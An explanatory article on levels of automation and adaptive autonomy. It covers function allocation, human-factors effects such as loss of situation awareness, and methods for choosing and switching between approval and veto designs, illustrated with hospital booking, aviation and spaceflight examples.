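# Testing levels of automation and adaptive autonomy during system development

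## Levels of automation and adaptive autonomy explained

Automation is the use of a machine to do work that a person would otherwise do. It is usually partial. An autopilot may hold an altitude while the pilot steers, and a hospital computer may suggest a drug dose and wait for a doctor to confirm it. The level of automation describes how much of a function the machine carries out, from none to all, and how much control the human keeps. This level may be fixed or may change while the system runs. When the system itself makes the change, engineers call this adaptive automation or adaptive autonomy.

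Every team that builds a partly automated system has to decide which functions the human performs and which the machine performs. This decision is called function allocation. Teams in aviation, air traffic control, nuclear power, driving and medicine have faced it for decades, and developers of AI agents (programs that plan and act on a user's behalf) face it now. One way to decide is to build several versions during development, each dividing the work differently, and observe how people perform with them. Most of the vocabulary for this kind of testing comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment.

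### The ten levels

The best-known scale of levels of automation comes from underwater engineering. By the 1970s, divers were working at depths that seriously endangered their lives, and nobody could build a robot that would do the job unattended. The alternative was a vehicle or mechanical arm that shared the work with a person at the surface. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were building such an arm. An operator could teach it to take a nut off a bolt, let the computer run the sequence, and take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

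In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, MIT engineers Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control remotely operated undersea machines and set out ten ways of dividing a decision between human and computer. Most later work uses the wording from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Paraphrased, the scale runs as follows.

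| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting or ignoring it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Approval |
| 6 | Carries out its choice after a set time | A veto within that time |
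| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Reading the notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own rules call for it | Possibly a notice |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | Nothing |

Suppose an air traffic controller has two aircraft on converging paths. At level 2, the software lists every turn or climb that would keep them apart. At level 4, it proposes one turn, and the controller radios the instruction to the pilot. At level 5, the controller clicks to approve the turn and the software sends the instruction. At level 6, the software sends it after a set time, such as thirty seconds, unless the controller cancels. At level 7, the software sends the instruction immediately and then displays what it sent.

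At level 5, the system sends an instruction only if the controller approves it. At level 6, it sends the instruction unless the controller vetoes it, so a controller who was looking at another part of the screen has the same effect as one who agreed. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the human is told afterwards. The numbers therefore rank the levels but don't measure how far apart they are.

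*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, reviews the dispute over scales like this one. Critics say the scales lack a scientific basis, assume a fixed division of work, and treat human and machine as interchangeable. Defenders reply that a scale gives "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, lets experimenters vary automation systematically and measure the effect on people, and doesn't prevent a system from moving between levels as it runs. The defenders' case is stronger for testing, because a team cannot compare two designs without some way of stating how they differ. The complaint about interchangeability is harder to dismiss, because handing a task to a machine changes the human's job as well as shrinking it, and a number between one and ten does not describe the new job.

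### The four stages

The ten levels mostly describe choosing an action and carrying it out, but much automation does neither. A smoke alarm, for example, only draws attention to something. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore separated the level of automation from its stage, meaning the part of the task that the machine performs, and distinguished four stages.

A patient recovering from surgery gives an example of each.

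1. **Gathering information.** A monitor tracks heart rate and blood pressure and alerts the nurse when the readings become abnormal.
2. **Analysing it.** Software combines the readings into a diagnosis: the patient is probably bleeding internally.
3. **Choosing an action.** Software recommends a treatment, such as fluids and a call to the surgeon.
4. **Carrying it out.** An automatic pump delivers the fluids.

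Each stage can have its own level of automation. For example, a hospital might let software make the diagnosis with no human input but leave the treatment entirely to a doctor. A description such as "a level 5 system" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the stage.

### Degree of automation, and its limits as a ranking

Experimenters often want to know whether one design has more automation than another across all stages, which they call the degree of automation. By convention, a design ranks higher if it has a higher level at the same stage, the same level at a later stage, or both. Researchers agree on the assumption that later stages count as more automation, but they have not measured this. The National Academies, however, treat "level" and "degree" as synonyms.

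The ranking works for some pairs of designs and breaks down for others. Here are three versions of the hospital system.

| Stage | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High | High | High |
| Analysing it | High | High | None |
| Choosing an action | None | Low | Low |
| Carrying it out | None | None | None |

Design B does everything A does and also lists possible treatments. It matches or exceeds both A and C at every stage, so it has a higher degree of automation than either.

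A and C cannot be ranked by how automated they are. A does more, producing a full diagnosis, but at an earlier stage. C does less, but at a later stage, where the software lists treatments after the doctor has made the diagnosis. Ranking them would require a way to convert differences in stage into differences in level, and none exists.

An invented formula might score none as 0, low as 1 and high as 2, multiply each score by a weight for its stage, and add the results. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, A scores 6 and C scores 5, so A looks more automated. With weights of 1, 2, 5 and 10, A still scores 6 but C scores 7, so C looks more automated even though neither system has changed. A team that tests A against C can learn which one doctors work better with, but it cannot attribute the difference to the amount of automation.

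### Who changes the level, and when

Each design so far has had one fixed profile. If the profile can change during use, the designers must also decide who has the authority to change it. Four arrangements are common, and aviation has an example of each.

| Kind | Who changes the level | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The designers | Before release | An autopilot does the same share of the work whenever it is on |
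| Adaptable | The operator | At any time during use | A pilot hands over more tasks before a busy approach |
| Adaptive | The system | When a trigger occurs | Software takes over tasks when sensors indicate that the pilot is overloaded |
| Hybrid | Both, under a rule that divides the authority | Normally the operator; the system in stated conditions | The pilot sets the level, but the system steps in when seconds remain |

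A trigger is the condition that makes an adaptive system change its level of automation. It may be an external event, such as rising ground ahead, or something about the operator, such as heart rate or a run of mistakes. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the National Academies cite as an adaptive system in service, takes over a fighter aircraft's controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

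An adaptable system leaves the human in charge and lets them prepare for the change, but it gives the operator one more decision to make, often when they have no attention to spare. An adaptive system makes that decision for the operator, who loses authority over it. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, a review of how people direct groups of robots, describe the hybrid, which they call "mixed-initiative", as a way to keep the advantages of both. In one version, the operator normally sets the level, and the system sets it only under special circumstances such as a hard time limit.

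The border between fixed and adaptable automation is less clear than it looks in the table. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army by Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), classes an ordinary autopilot as fixed ("static" in the review) even though the pilot switches it on and off. The National Academies glossary counts automation as adaptable if a human can activate it during operation, which would include the same autopilot. Because the labels are used differently, anyone comparing experiments has to check what the participants could change.

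### Autonomy and capability

The level of automation measures a system's autonomy, which is how far it may act without a human. This is separate from the system's capability, or what it can do.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish autonomy from ability in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. An agent that scores well on tests of ability still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs all day with nobody watching. They conclude that autonomy is the developer's decision, and they propose levels for AI agents defined by the role left to the user.

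*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for the oil company ExxonMobil. An assessment of capability sets the highest level at which a system could run, and a separate judgement about risk sets the level at which it may run, which is often lower. The paper compares this to the workplace, where an employee may be able to sign a contract but still need a manager's approval.

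The ceiling depends on the task, though. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker system may get more freedom than a stronger one if its scope is narrow enough. The arithmetic agent, for example, is safe to leave alone because it can do so little. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, turn this into a design rule: the less chance a human has to catch errors, the fewer consequential actions the system should have available. They add that low autonomy in high-stakes work is often intentional and not a sign of a deficient product.

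Hussein and Abbass warn that people over-rely on a system that has more freedom than its abilities justify, and that a system with less freedom than it could handle is underused. They also note that the right level of freedom depends on the human's state as well as the machine.

### What automation does to the human

Almost every study of automation considers workload, the mental demand that a task places on the operator. Operators miss things when workload is too high, but too little workload also does harm because attention drifts when there is nothing to do. Automation can lower or raise workload, since it removes some tasks but adds the task of supervising the machine.

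Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley, the human factors researcher who defined it this way, treats these as three levels, each building on the one before. A nurse may notice that a patient's blood pressure is falling, understand that the patient is bleeding, and foresee shock within minutes. A nurse who only notices the falling pressure cannot yet act on it.

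Operators who lose situation awareness while a machine does the work are slow to notice and understand faults, so they take over late or badly. The National Academies trace this out-of-the-loop problem to several causes. People are poor at watching for rare events, and they come to trust a machine that has worked well so far. Many systems display little about what they are doing. A person who only watches is also less engaged than one who acts, even when both see the same screen.

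*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why this is so hard to avoid. It deals mainly with chemical plants and other process industries. Bainbridge observed that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. The operator is left with whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, and they usually include the hardest tasks: spotting that the automatic controls have failed, finding out why, and taking over.

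The human is then poorly prepared to do them. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a novice. The operator will probably have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

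An operator called in by an alarm also lacks knowledge of the current state of the process, because they have had no time to observe it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Operators also cannot be relied on to monitor automation. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator has no sound basis for judging whether a computer's decisions are right as it makes them, if the company installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator.

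Bainbridge's last irony is that automated systems that hardly ever need a human may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice. The paper draws on other people's studies, reports no new experiment, and does not establish how large these effects are or at which levels of automation they begin. But it explains why a designer cannot find the best level simply by automating as much as the technology permits.

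More automation generally improves results and reduces the human's workload while the machine works properly, but it also tends to leave the human less able to cope when the machine fails. This trade-off is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees have farther to fall.

### Why the level is a question for development

A team could in principle change a product's level of automation after release, but this is difficult because so much else depends on that level.

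Suppose the air traffic software described earlier moves one step on the scale, from approval to veto. The screen, which previously needed to show a proposal and a button, now needs a countdown and a way of drawing the controller's eye to it in time. Training has to change as well, because controllers must learn to recognise a bad instruction within thirty seconds. If the software saves them effort, managers may assign more aircraft to each controller, and staffing will come to rely on that saving. The developers must also revise the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. They can no longer base it on a human check of every instruction, and must instead show that a busy controller will stop a wrong one before the time runs out.

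If thirty seconds then turns out to be too short, going back to approval means redoing all of this and finding the extra controllers. For such reasons, the National Academies say that teams must address the level of automation in system design. They also describe a wider practice, human-systems integration, in which teams consider staffing, training, equipment design and safety together from the earliest concepts onward. Safin and Balta similarly argue that designers of AI agents should consider responsibility, the ability to audit and the ability to undo an action from the start, rather than retrofit them after deployment.

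Zheng and colleagues present permitted autonomy as something an organisation can raise or lower over time without reassessing the system's capability. In software, this may only require changing one setting, but retraining the operators and hiring more of them takes far longer.

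## Listing candidate designs and narrowing them by calculation

Because trials with operators are slow, a development team can usually compare only a few designs that way. Even a modest product has hundreds of possible designs, so teams do most of the choosing on paper or in a computer model, before anyone tries a prototype.

### Breaking the job into functions

Suppose a hospital receives letters from family doctors referring patients to its specialists. For each letter, staff collect the patient's records, judge how urgent the case is and book an appointment. Sometimes they move another patient's appointment to make room, or refuse the referral because the patient does not need a specialist. The hospital wants software to do part of this work.

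The team first breaks the job into functions. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a European aviation project's guide for people without expertise in human factors, uses hierarchical task analysis, which splits a goal into tasks and the tasks into subtasks until each is small enough to assign to someone. The guide covers the existing system and its tasks first, then the allocation of functions, then the risks of the proposed design. A team that starts instead from what new software can do tends to automate that and leave the rest to the operators, who end up with the arbitrary collection of tasks that Bainbridge described.

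An older shortcut compares people with machines one ability at a time. The psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues drew up the best-known list in 1951. Its entries include judgement and improvisation as human strengths, and speed and repetition as machine strengths. Critics object that such a list is too general to settle a real case. Whether a clerk or a program reads referral letters better depends on the letters, and the designer rarely has data on that. *Function Allocation* (2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, reviews the literature on Fitts's list and on levels of automation for techniques that offer designers more than descriptions of roles.

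For each function, the team then writes down the stage it belongs to and every level of automation someone could seriously propose. The table lists these for the hospital. Its numbers are levels on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. At level 4 the software suggests an action, at 5 it acts on approval, at 6 it acts unless someone vetoes, and at 7 it acts and then informs. Functions that only gather or analyse information have rough grades instead.

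| Function | Stage | Levels considered | Levels left | Reason for striking out the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the letter and records | Gathering information | Low, high | High | Too slow by hand for the number of letters |
| Judge urgency | Analysing it | None, low, high | None, low, high | – |
| Book a free appointment | Choosing and carrying out | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 | Too slow if clerks enter every booking |
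| Move another patient's appointment | Choosing and carrying out | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4, 5 | Hard to reverse |
| Refuse the referral | Choosing and carrying out | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 4 | Law |

Combining the levels considered gives 2 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 384 candidate designs for this small product.

### Striking out what cannot work

Three kinds of constraint remove most of them without any study of people: time limits, consequences that nobody can undo, and law.

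Time limits set a minimum level of automation. A person cannot react fast enough for some jobs, such as shutting down a rocket engine within a fraction of a second when it is about to fail. The hospital's letters are less urgent, but there are too many for clerks to look up every record and type in every booking.

Irreversible consequences usually set a maximum level of automation. A NASA design standard for human spaceflight requires a system to get an operator's confirmation before completing any critical, hazardous, irreversible or destructive command. On the ten-level scale, level 5 is the highest that meets this requirement. The hospital has a milder version of the problem, because a clerk cannot easily undo a change once the software has told the patient the new date and given the old one to someone else.

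Law can also set a maximum level of automation. Suppose only a doctor may legally refuse a referral in this country, and the hospital's lawyers doubt that clicking "approve" on a refusal drafted by software counts as a doctor's decision. The team would then rule out levels 5 and 6, leaving designs in which the doctor either decides unaided or receives a suggestion and writes the refusal.

These constraints reduce the 384 designs to 1 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36. For some jobs they leave none, because the minimum level of automation is higher than the maximum. For example, firing an escape system to pull a crew away from a failing rocket is irreversible, but waiting for confirmation may kill the crew. The design team then has to change the job, such as by detecting the failure earlier, or get an exception to the rule requiring confirmation.

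### Two passes: people first, then reliability and cost

Parasuraman and colleagues intended their model of stages and levels partly as a procedure for making this choice. The designer goes through the remaining candidates twice.

In the first pass, the designer considers how each candidate would affect the mental workload and situation awareness of the people who work with it, and whether it would lead to complacency (checking the machine too little because it is usually right) or loss of skill. This gives a range of acceptable levels for each function. In the second pass, the designer looks within that range and considers how reliable the automation is, how much harm a wrong decision or action would do, and how easily the system would fit with the equipment around it. If the second pass changes the design, the designer needs to reassess the effects on people.

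The order matters because a reliability figure describes only the machine. A clerk who has got used to software that books 98% of appointments correctly may miss the other 2%, even if that rate makes the software seem ready to work alone.

Here is how the first pass might go for the hospital:

- **Judging urgency.** With no automation, nurses have to read every letter in full, and their workload is too high. The team keeps low automation, in which the software highlights worrying phrases, and high automation, in which it assigns an urgency category.
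- **Booking a free appointment.** At level 7 the clerks only receive notices of bookings already made, and the team expects them to stop reading these. Levels 5 and 6 remain.
- **Moving an appointment.** Level 4 makes the clerk retype a change that the software has already worked out, which adds work without telling the clerk anything new. The team keeps level 5.
- **Refusing a referral.** A doctor who sees a suggested refusal may read the letter less carefully, so the team keeps level 1.

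Four designs remain after the first pass. In the second, the team finds that the software assigns most urgency categories correctly but has processed few letters about rare cancers, where a wrong category could lead to a patient's death. The team therefore rules out high automation for judging urgency, which leaves two designs. They differ only in whether the software books a free appointment after a clerk approves it or books it unless a clerk vetoes it.

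These judgements about people come mostly from experiments on other tasks, and researchers dispute how well the level of automation predicts performance. A first pass can rule out a design that is plainly bad for its operators, but it cannot rank two designs that are close in merit.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has a stricter rule in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors design standard. The rule is that designers should automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement. Taken literally, it would exclude any move from approval to veto, however much time the move saved. Parasuraman and colleagues allow such a move if the people can still do their part.

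### Scoring each function

In 2003, the NASA engineers Proud, Hart and Mrozinski tried to quantify judgements of this kind in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*. They were developing flight management software for the Orbital Space Plane, a planned crewed spacecraft, and could find no standard method for deciding how autonomous each of its functions should be.

They sorted the functions into four types (observe, orient, decide and act), using terms from the US military strategist John Boyd. The types correspond closely to the four stages of automation. Each type has its own eight-level scale, so the numbers do not match those of the ten-level scale. At level 3 of NASA's scale for acting, the computer acts after approval. At levels 4 and 5 it acts unless someone vetoes in time, and at level 6 it acts, informs the human and allows an override afterwards.

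Designers, programmers and operators answer 35 questions about a function, most of them on a five-point scale. A spreadsheet calculates two limits from their answers. The trust limit is the highest level at which people would trust the function. It depends partly on whether the developers can foresee every situation, how well a person can understand the output, and how much checking the function needs before it could run alone. The cost/benefit limit is the level that gives the best return on the work of building the function. It depends partly on how much time a human would have to respond, how many lines of code the function needs, and how much mental work it would save. The team designs the function to the lower of the two limits.

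An early version combined all the answers into one score. The engineers abandoned it because a function must be both trusted and worth building, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other. With two limits, a team can also see where to spend its effort. It can raise a low trust limit with test projects and training, and a low cost/benefit limit by making the function cheaper or more useful.

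Proud and colleagues published scores for 137 functions. Four of these functions concern a pad abort, a crew's emergency escape from a rocket still on the launch pad.

| Pad abort function | Type | Trust limit | Cost/benefit limit | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for the need to abort | Observe | 4.00 | 7.38 | 4.00 |
| Evaluate the situation | Orient | 5.74 | 6.25 | 5.74 |
| Decide whether to abort | Decide | 5.84 | 6.50 | 5.84 |
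| Carry out the abort | Act | 6.76 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

The scores for the decision and its execution are high because time is so short. The lower limit for selecting a landing site during the return to Earth was only 3.75, and the constraint there was cost and benefit.

These numbers are less exact than they look, because the engineers had not yet calibrated the spreadsheet. A score of 5 did not reliably correspond to level 5 on the scale, and they advised using the scores only to see which functions tended towards more autonomy. Even that use is doubtful when comparing different types of function. The engineers reported that "decide" functions tended to be the least autonomous in every phase of flight, but in their results for the ascent, all three "observe" functions scored 4.00, while the six "decide" functions scored from 4.09 to 6.56. Across the whole list, 29 of the 30 "observe" functions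 had a trust limit of 4.00, which suggests that the trust questions hardly distinguished between them.

A further difficulty with using trust as a limit is that people also trust machines they ought to check, and a trust score does not show how well they would catch an error. Parasuraman and colleagues' first pass covers this under complacency. NASA nevertheless continued with the approach, and Hart (2009), in *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions*, applied a later version to the rendezvous and docking functions of another planned spacecraft, the Crew Exploration Vehicle.

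### What people and machines need from each other

Scores for individual functions give designers little information about how the people and machines will work together. The roboticist Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed interdependence analysis to provide it. The analysis is part of a wider method called coactive design, in which designers treat human and machine as collaborators who rely on each other, rather than as a boss who assigns tasks and a subordinate who completes them.

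The designer draws up a table of subtasks and rates every member of the team, human or machine, in two roles. As a performer, a member may be able to do the subtask alone, do it but not reliably, contribute with help, or not do it at all. As a supporter, a member may be able to make the work faster or more reliable, may be indispensable, or may have nothing to offer. Wherever one member could support another, the designer writes down three requirements:

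- **Observe:** what each needs to see of the other's state and of the task.
- **Predict:** what each needs to be able to expect the other to do.
- **Direct:** how each can change what the other does.

A table for booking an appointment at the hospital might look like this.

| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can support it | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the letter to a clinic | Software, with some errors | Clerk, by catching errors | The clerk sees why the software chose the clinic, knows which kinds of letter it handles badly, and can change the clinic |
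| Find out whether the patient needs an interpreter | Clerk, by telephone | Software, by holding the appointment | The software receives the answer; the clerk knows how long it will hold the appointment and can extend that time |
| Send the confirmation | Software | Clerk, by stopping a wrong one | The clerk sees when it will go out and can stop it |

The second row shows a fault in the veto design. If the clerk is on the telephone with the patient when the countdown ends, the software will confirm an appointment without the interpreter. The clerk needs a way to pause the countdown, which the designers could not have learned from the design's position on a scale of levels. The first row shows that both designs need the software to display its reasons, but a clerk with a few seconds to veto needs to understand them much faster than one who can wait before approving.

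The method's table grows quickly as the designer adds subtasks and team members, and it lists ways of supporting a task without showing how useful each one is. NASA's scores have faults too, but they give a team some order in which to consider its functions.

In *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats*, Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2023) compared coactive design, planning by levels of automation, and mixed initiative, in which human and machine each contribute what they do best at the time. They expected levels of automation to work well in simple and stable conditions, where a team can decide in advance who does what, and coactive design to do better in complex and changing conditions, which demand constant feedback. They then drew on workshops with military officers to rate the three approaches for a case in which F-35 fighters and drones face enemy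 air defences.

Stensrud and colleagues conclude that the case largely agreed with their theory, but their ratings only partly agree with it. For complex air defences, they rated coordination "high" with levels of automation and only "medium" with coactive design, whose advantage was its lower cost. When the situation changed quickly, coordination fell to "medium" with levels of automation but stayed "high" with mixed initiative. The ratings are preliminary judgements, not measurements. They fit the view that levels of automation are a good way to plan a predictable job, provided someone also works out what human and machine need from each other.

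### Team design patterns

In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO set out to combine the two. They kept NASA's eight levels and named each one, such as "task delegation" for level 4 and "goal delegation" for level 6. They also marked whether the human is "in the loop" (taking part in the work), "on the loop" (watching and able to intervene) or "out of the loop". They then used the levels to write team design patterns, which are reusable templates for recurring kinds of teamwork. Each pattern describes who does what, what the human and the system must be capable of, and the advantages and disadvantages the designers expect.

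Their example was a naval patrol by a group of uncrewed boats. They wrote one pattern that stayed at NASA's level 4 and another that stayed at level 6, and built an interface for each. Two naval experts worked through a scenario that escalated from calm to an immediate threat. Neither pattern was better throughout the scenario, so the researchers wrote a third that mixed the levels and showed it to two more experts.

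In the mixed pattern, the software gathers and interprets sensor data largely by itself, though the operator can call up the details. It ranks possible actions and explains the ranking, which the operator can overrule. It performs routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping the boats apart, but waits for the operator before taking dangerous or escalating actions. Van Tuijn and colleagues warn that operators may lose track of which mode is active, and may rely too much on the software's early interpretation and intervene late.

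The experts preferred different levels for different steps, which supports choosing a level for each function. Four experts are too few to show that the mixed pattern works, and the researchers say they have not yet fully evaluated its claimed advantages.

In the mode that van Tuijn and colleagues call "human-approved execution", which they intend for safety-critical and escalating actions, the boats act after explicit approval or when a visible countdown ends. This is a veto, level 6 on the ten-level scale, and it would fail NASA's requirement for confirmation. A team that writes patterns should state what happens if the human does nothing, because a mode's label can easily hide that choice.

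### Comparing expected costs

The hospital must make the same choice between approval and veto, but with much lower stakes. The team can now begin to calculate.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, provide a criterion for deciding whether a human or a machine should watch for failures. Both make two kinds of mistake. They miss real failures, and they raise false alarms when nothing is wrong. The criterion weighs these mistakes by how often they occur and how much they cost. In simplified form:

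*Expected cost per check = p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F*

Here *p* is the probability that a failure is present, *m* is the share of failures that the observer misses, and *f* is the share of normal cases in which the observer raises a false alarm. *M* and *F* are the costs of a miss and a false alarm, relative to a correct decision. The designer calculates the cost using the human's error rates and then the machine's, and chooses the observer with the lower cost.

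Whether a human or a machine is the better choice for detecting failures depends heavily on how often failures occur. Suppose a human misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases, while a machine misses 2% and raises a false alarm in 5%. If one check in a thousand involves a failure, then in 100,000 checks the machine will catch 8 more failures than the human and raise 3,996 more false alarms. The machine is the better choice only if a miss does at least 500 times as much harm as a false alarm. If failures are ten times as common, the machine catches 80 more of them for about the same number of extra false alarms, and the threshold falls to about 50 times as much harm.

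Sheridan and Parasuraman note that designers can also compare different modes of automation in this way. Suppose the hospital's software makes 1,000 bookings and gets 20 wrong. A clerk who must approve every booking spends 30 seconds on each and catches 70% of the errors. A clerk who only vetoes bad bookings spends 5 seconds on each booking and catches 40%. The last column shows the results if the clerks become inattentive and catch only 10%.

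| | Approval | Veto | Veto with inattentive clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks' time for 1,000 bookings | 8.3 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Time saved compared with approval | – | 6.9 hours | 6.9 hours |
| Extra errors missed | – | 6 | 12 |
| Veto pays if a missed error costs less than | – | 1.16 hours | 0.58 hours |

The veto saves 6.9 hours of work but lets through 6 more errors, so it saves time overall only if each missed error wastes less than about 70 minutes. Twenty minutes of rebooking is within that limit, but a specialist's whole morning is not. When the clerks catch only 10% of errors, the limit falls to about 35 minutes.

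The same limit follows from a general formula:

*Limit = time saved per case ÷ (error rate × difference in catch rates)*

For the attentive clerks, this is 25 seconds ÷ (0.02 × 0.30), or about 4,170 seconds. The team can find most of these inputs without a full trial. It can time clerks at a mock-up of the screen and measure the software's error rate by running it on old letters whose correct bookings are known. But it needs a trial to measure the catch rates, because they depend on how people behave after hundreds of correct bookings in a row.

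Testing must measure the catch rate for both designs. Clerks who approve hundreds of bookings a day may start to click without reading. If their catch rate also falls to 40%, approval takes 6.9 hours longer than the veto and catches no more errors, so the veto is better whatever an error costs.

The calculation also assumes that every error wastes the same amount of time. Suppose that 5 of the 6 extra errors waste twenty minutes each and the sixth wastes ten hours because a patient's operation has to be postponed. The average is then 1.9 hours, well above the limit, even though most of the errors are trivial. The hospital might do best to require approval for bookings linked to an operation and allow a veto for the rest.

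The arithmetic leaves out some effects, such as the correct bookings that a hurried clerk cancels by mistake. It also relies on an average. That is adequate for a hospital's routine appointments, but few people would accept it for the naval boats, where one error could be catastrophic. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. One alternative in decision theory is to choose the design whose worst outcome is least bad.

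### Simulating the division of work

An expected-cost calculation treats each case separately, but in real work, cases arrive together and tasks wait for one another. Suppose the software makes 20 bookings at once and gives the clerk 60 seconds to veto them. If each booking takes 5 seconds to check, the clerk can look at only 12, and the other 8 go through unseen. The clerk has plenty of time on average, so the calculation would not reveal this problem.

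The aerospace engineers Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014) argue that many effects of a function allocation appear only as the work unfolds, especially if human and machine have to coordinate closely. A computer simulation of the work can show these effects. They describe how to build one in *Measuring human-automation function allocation* and a companion paper, *Modeling human-automation function allocation*.

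The designer supplies a list of actions. For each action, the model includes how long it takes, what information and tools it needs, and what information it produces. The designer then specifies who carries out each action and who is responsible for the result. A robot may tighten a bolt, for example, but it cannot be responsible for the result, so a person has to supervise it. The designer chooses whether that person steers the robot, watches it, gives it a command beforehand or checks its work afterwards. The program adds this supervision to the person's own tasks.

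The simulation then steps through the actions in chronological order. An action waits if its tool is in use or the person responsible is busy. This produces a timeline for each team member, from which the designer can calculate how long the job takes, how long each member is idle, how many actions each performs, and how often they have to exchange information or hand over a tool. Pritchett, Kim and Feigh developed measures for eight issues, including workload and the stability of the work environment. Designers can apply the same measures to a simulation with real operators to check whether the model's predictions were correct.

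Pritchett and Feigh later worked with other engineers on a simulated repair outside a spacecraft. The team consisted of one astronaut outside, one inside, a robot arm, a humanoid robot, a free-flying robot and mission control, with a ten-second communication delay. They had to inspect a panel, a filter and some wiring, and repair or replace any faulty parts. The engineers compared three ways of dividing the work, and tried one of them with two ways of supervising the arm.

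| How the work was divided | How the astronaut supervised the arm | Length of mission |
|---|---|---|
| Each member does one whole function | Steers it by hand | 86 minutes |
| Each member does one whole function | Gives a command, then checks the result | 63 minutes |
| Actions that share tools or information stay with one member | Steers it by hand | 81 minutes |
| As much as possible happens at once | Steers it by hand | 71 minutes |

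Changing how the astronaut supervised a single robot, without redistributing the tasks, saved 23 minutes, whereas redistributing them saved at most 15. While steering the arm, the astronaut could not do the inspections, and the rest of the team had to wait for the results. The change in supervision also reduced the information that team members had to exchange by 13%. Under the same form of supervision, the division of tasks with the most work done in parallel was the fastest of the three, but it needed the most messages and tool handovers, which would be a serious disadvantage over a poor radio link.

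Simulations of this kind take little enough computing time to repeat for thousands of designs, so they are a good way to find bottlenecks early. In the repair study, the simulated astronauts and robots carried out their actions correctly, so better training will not remove any long waits that a design produced.

For the same reason, these models reveal little about human error. The designer can make a simulated robot fail, but whether the simulated astronaut notices depends on an assumption the designer entered. The number of actions in a timeline is only a rough guide to mental workload, though some developers use such models in prototypes in place of sensors. The models also do not show whether people will trust the machine too much, let their attention drift or lose their skill. For the hospital, a simulation could show how many bookings reach a clerk in time, but the share of wrong bookings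 the clerk would catch is a guess until real clerks have used a prototype.

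## Designing the rules by which autonomy changes

The hospital had two designs left for booking a free appointment. The software could book after a clerk approved, or book unless a clerk vetoed. The team could also build both and switch between them, using approval in quiet hours, when clerks have time to read each booking, and the veto when letters pile up. It would then need rules for switching, most of which it could check before any clerk saw a prototype.

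Such a scheme involves four choices:

- **Which functions may change hands.** The hospital might let only the booking of free appointments vary. Refusing a referral would stay with a doctor however long the queue grew.
- **What triggers a change.** The trigger might be a queue of more than 40 letters.
- **Who authorises it.** The software might switch by itself, switch unless a clerk objects, or propose the switch and wait. The answer can differ by direction. A clerk loses little when software takes over a booking that the clerk can take back, but software that returns work without asking may return it to someone who is on the telephone.
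- **How fast it may reverse.** If the queue hovers around 40, a rule with no delay will change the mode each time a letter arrives or leaves.

These choices affect one another. A team can accept an unreliable trigger if a person must confirm every change, but each false trigger then interrupts that person.

### What can trigger a change

Designers use five main classes of trigger.

| Trigger | Example | Strength | Typical error |
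|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Clerks book by hand for ten minutes every hour to stay in practice | Everyone knows when the change will come | It may come at a bad moment |
| Critical event | Software takes the controls when an aircraft is about to hit the ground | Directly linked to the need for help | Ignores the person: an expert may not need help, and a tired operator may need it before any listed event occurs |
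| Operator performance | A controller answers radio calls more slowly | Measures the results that matter | Comes late, because people can hide overload for a while by trying harder |
| Physiological signals | Heart rate, pupil size or brain activity changes | Available even when the operator has nothing to do | One signal can have several causes, and people differ |
| Predictive model | A forecast shows a traffic peak in five minutes | Leaves time to prepare | The peak may never come |

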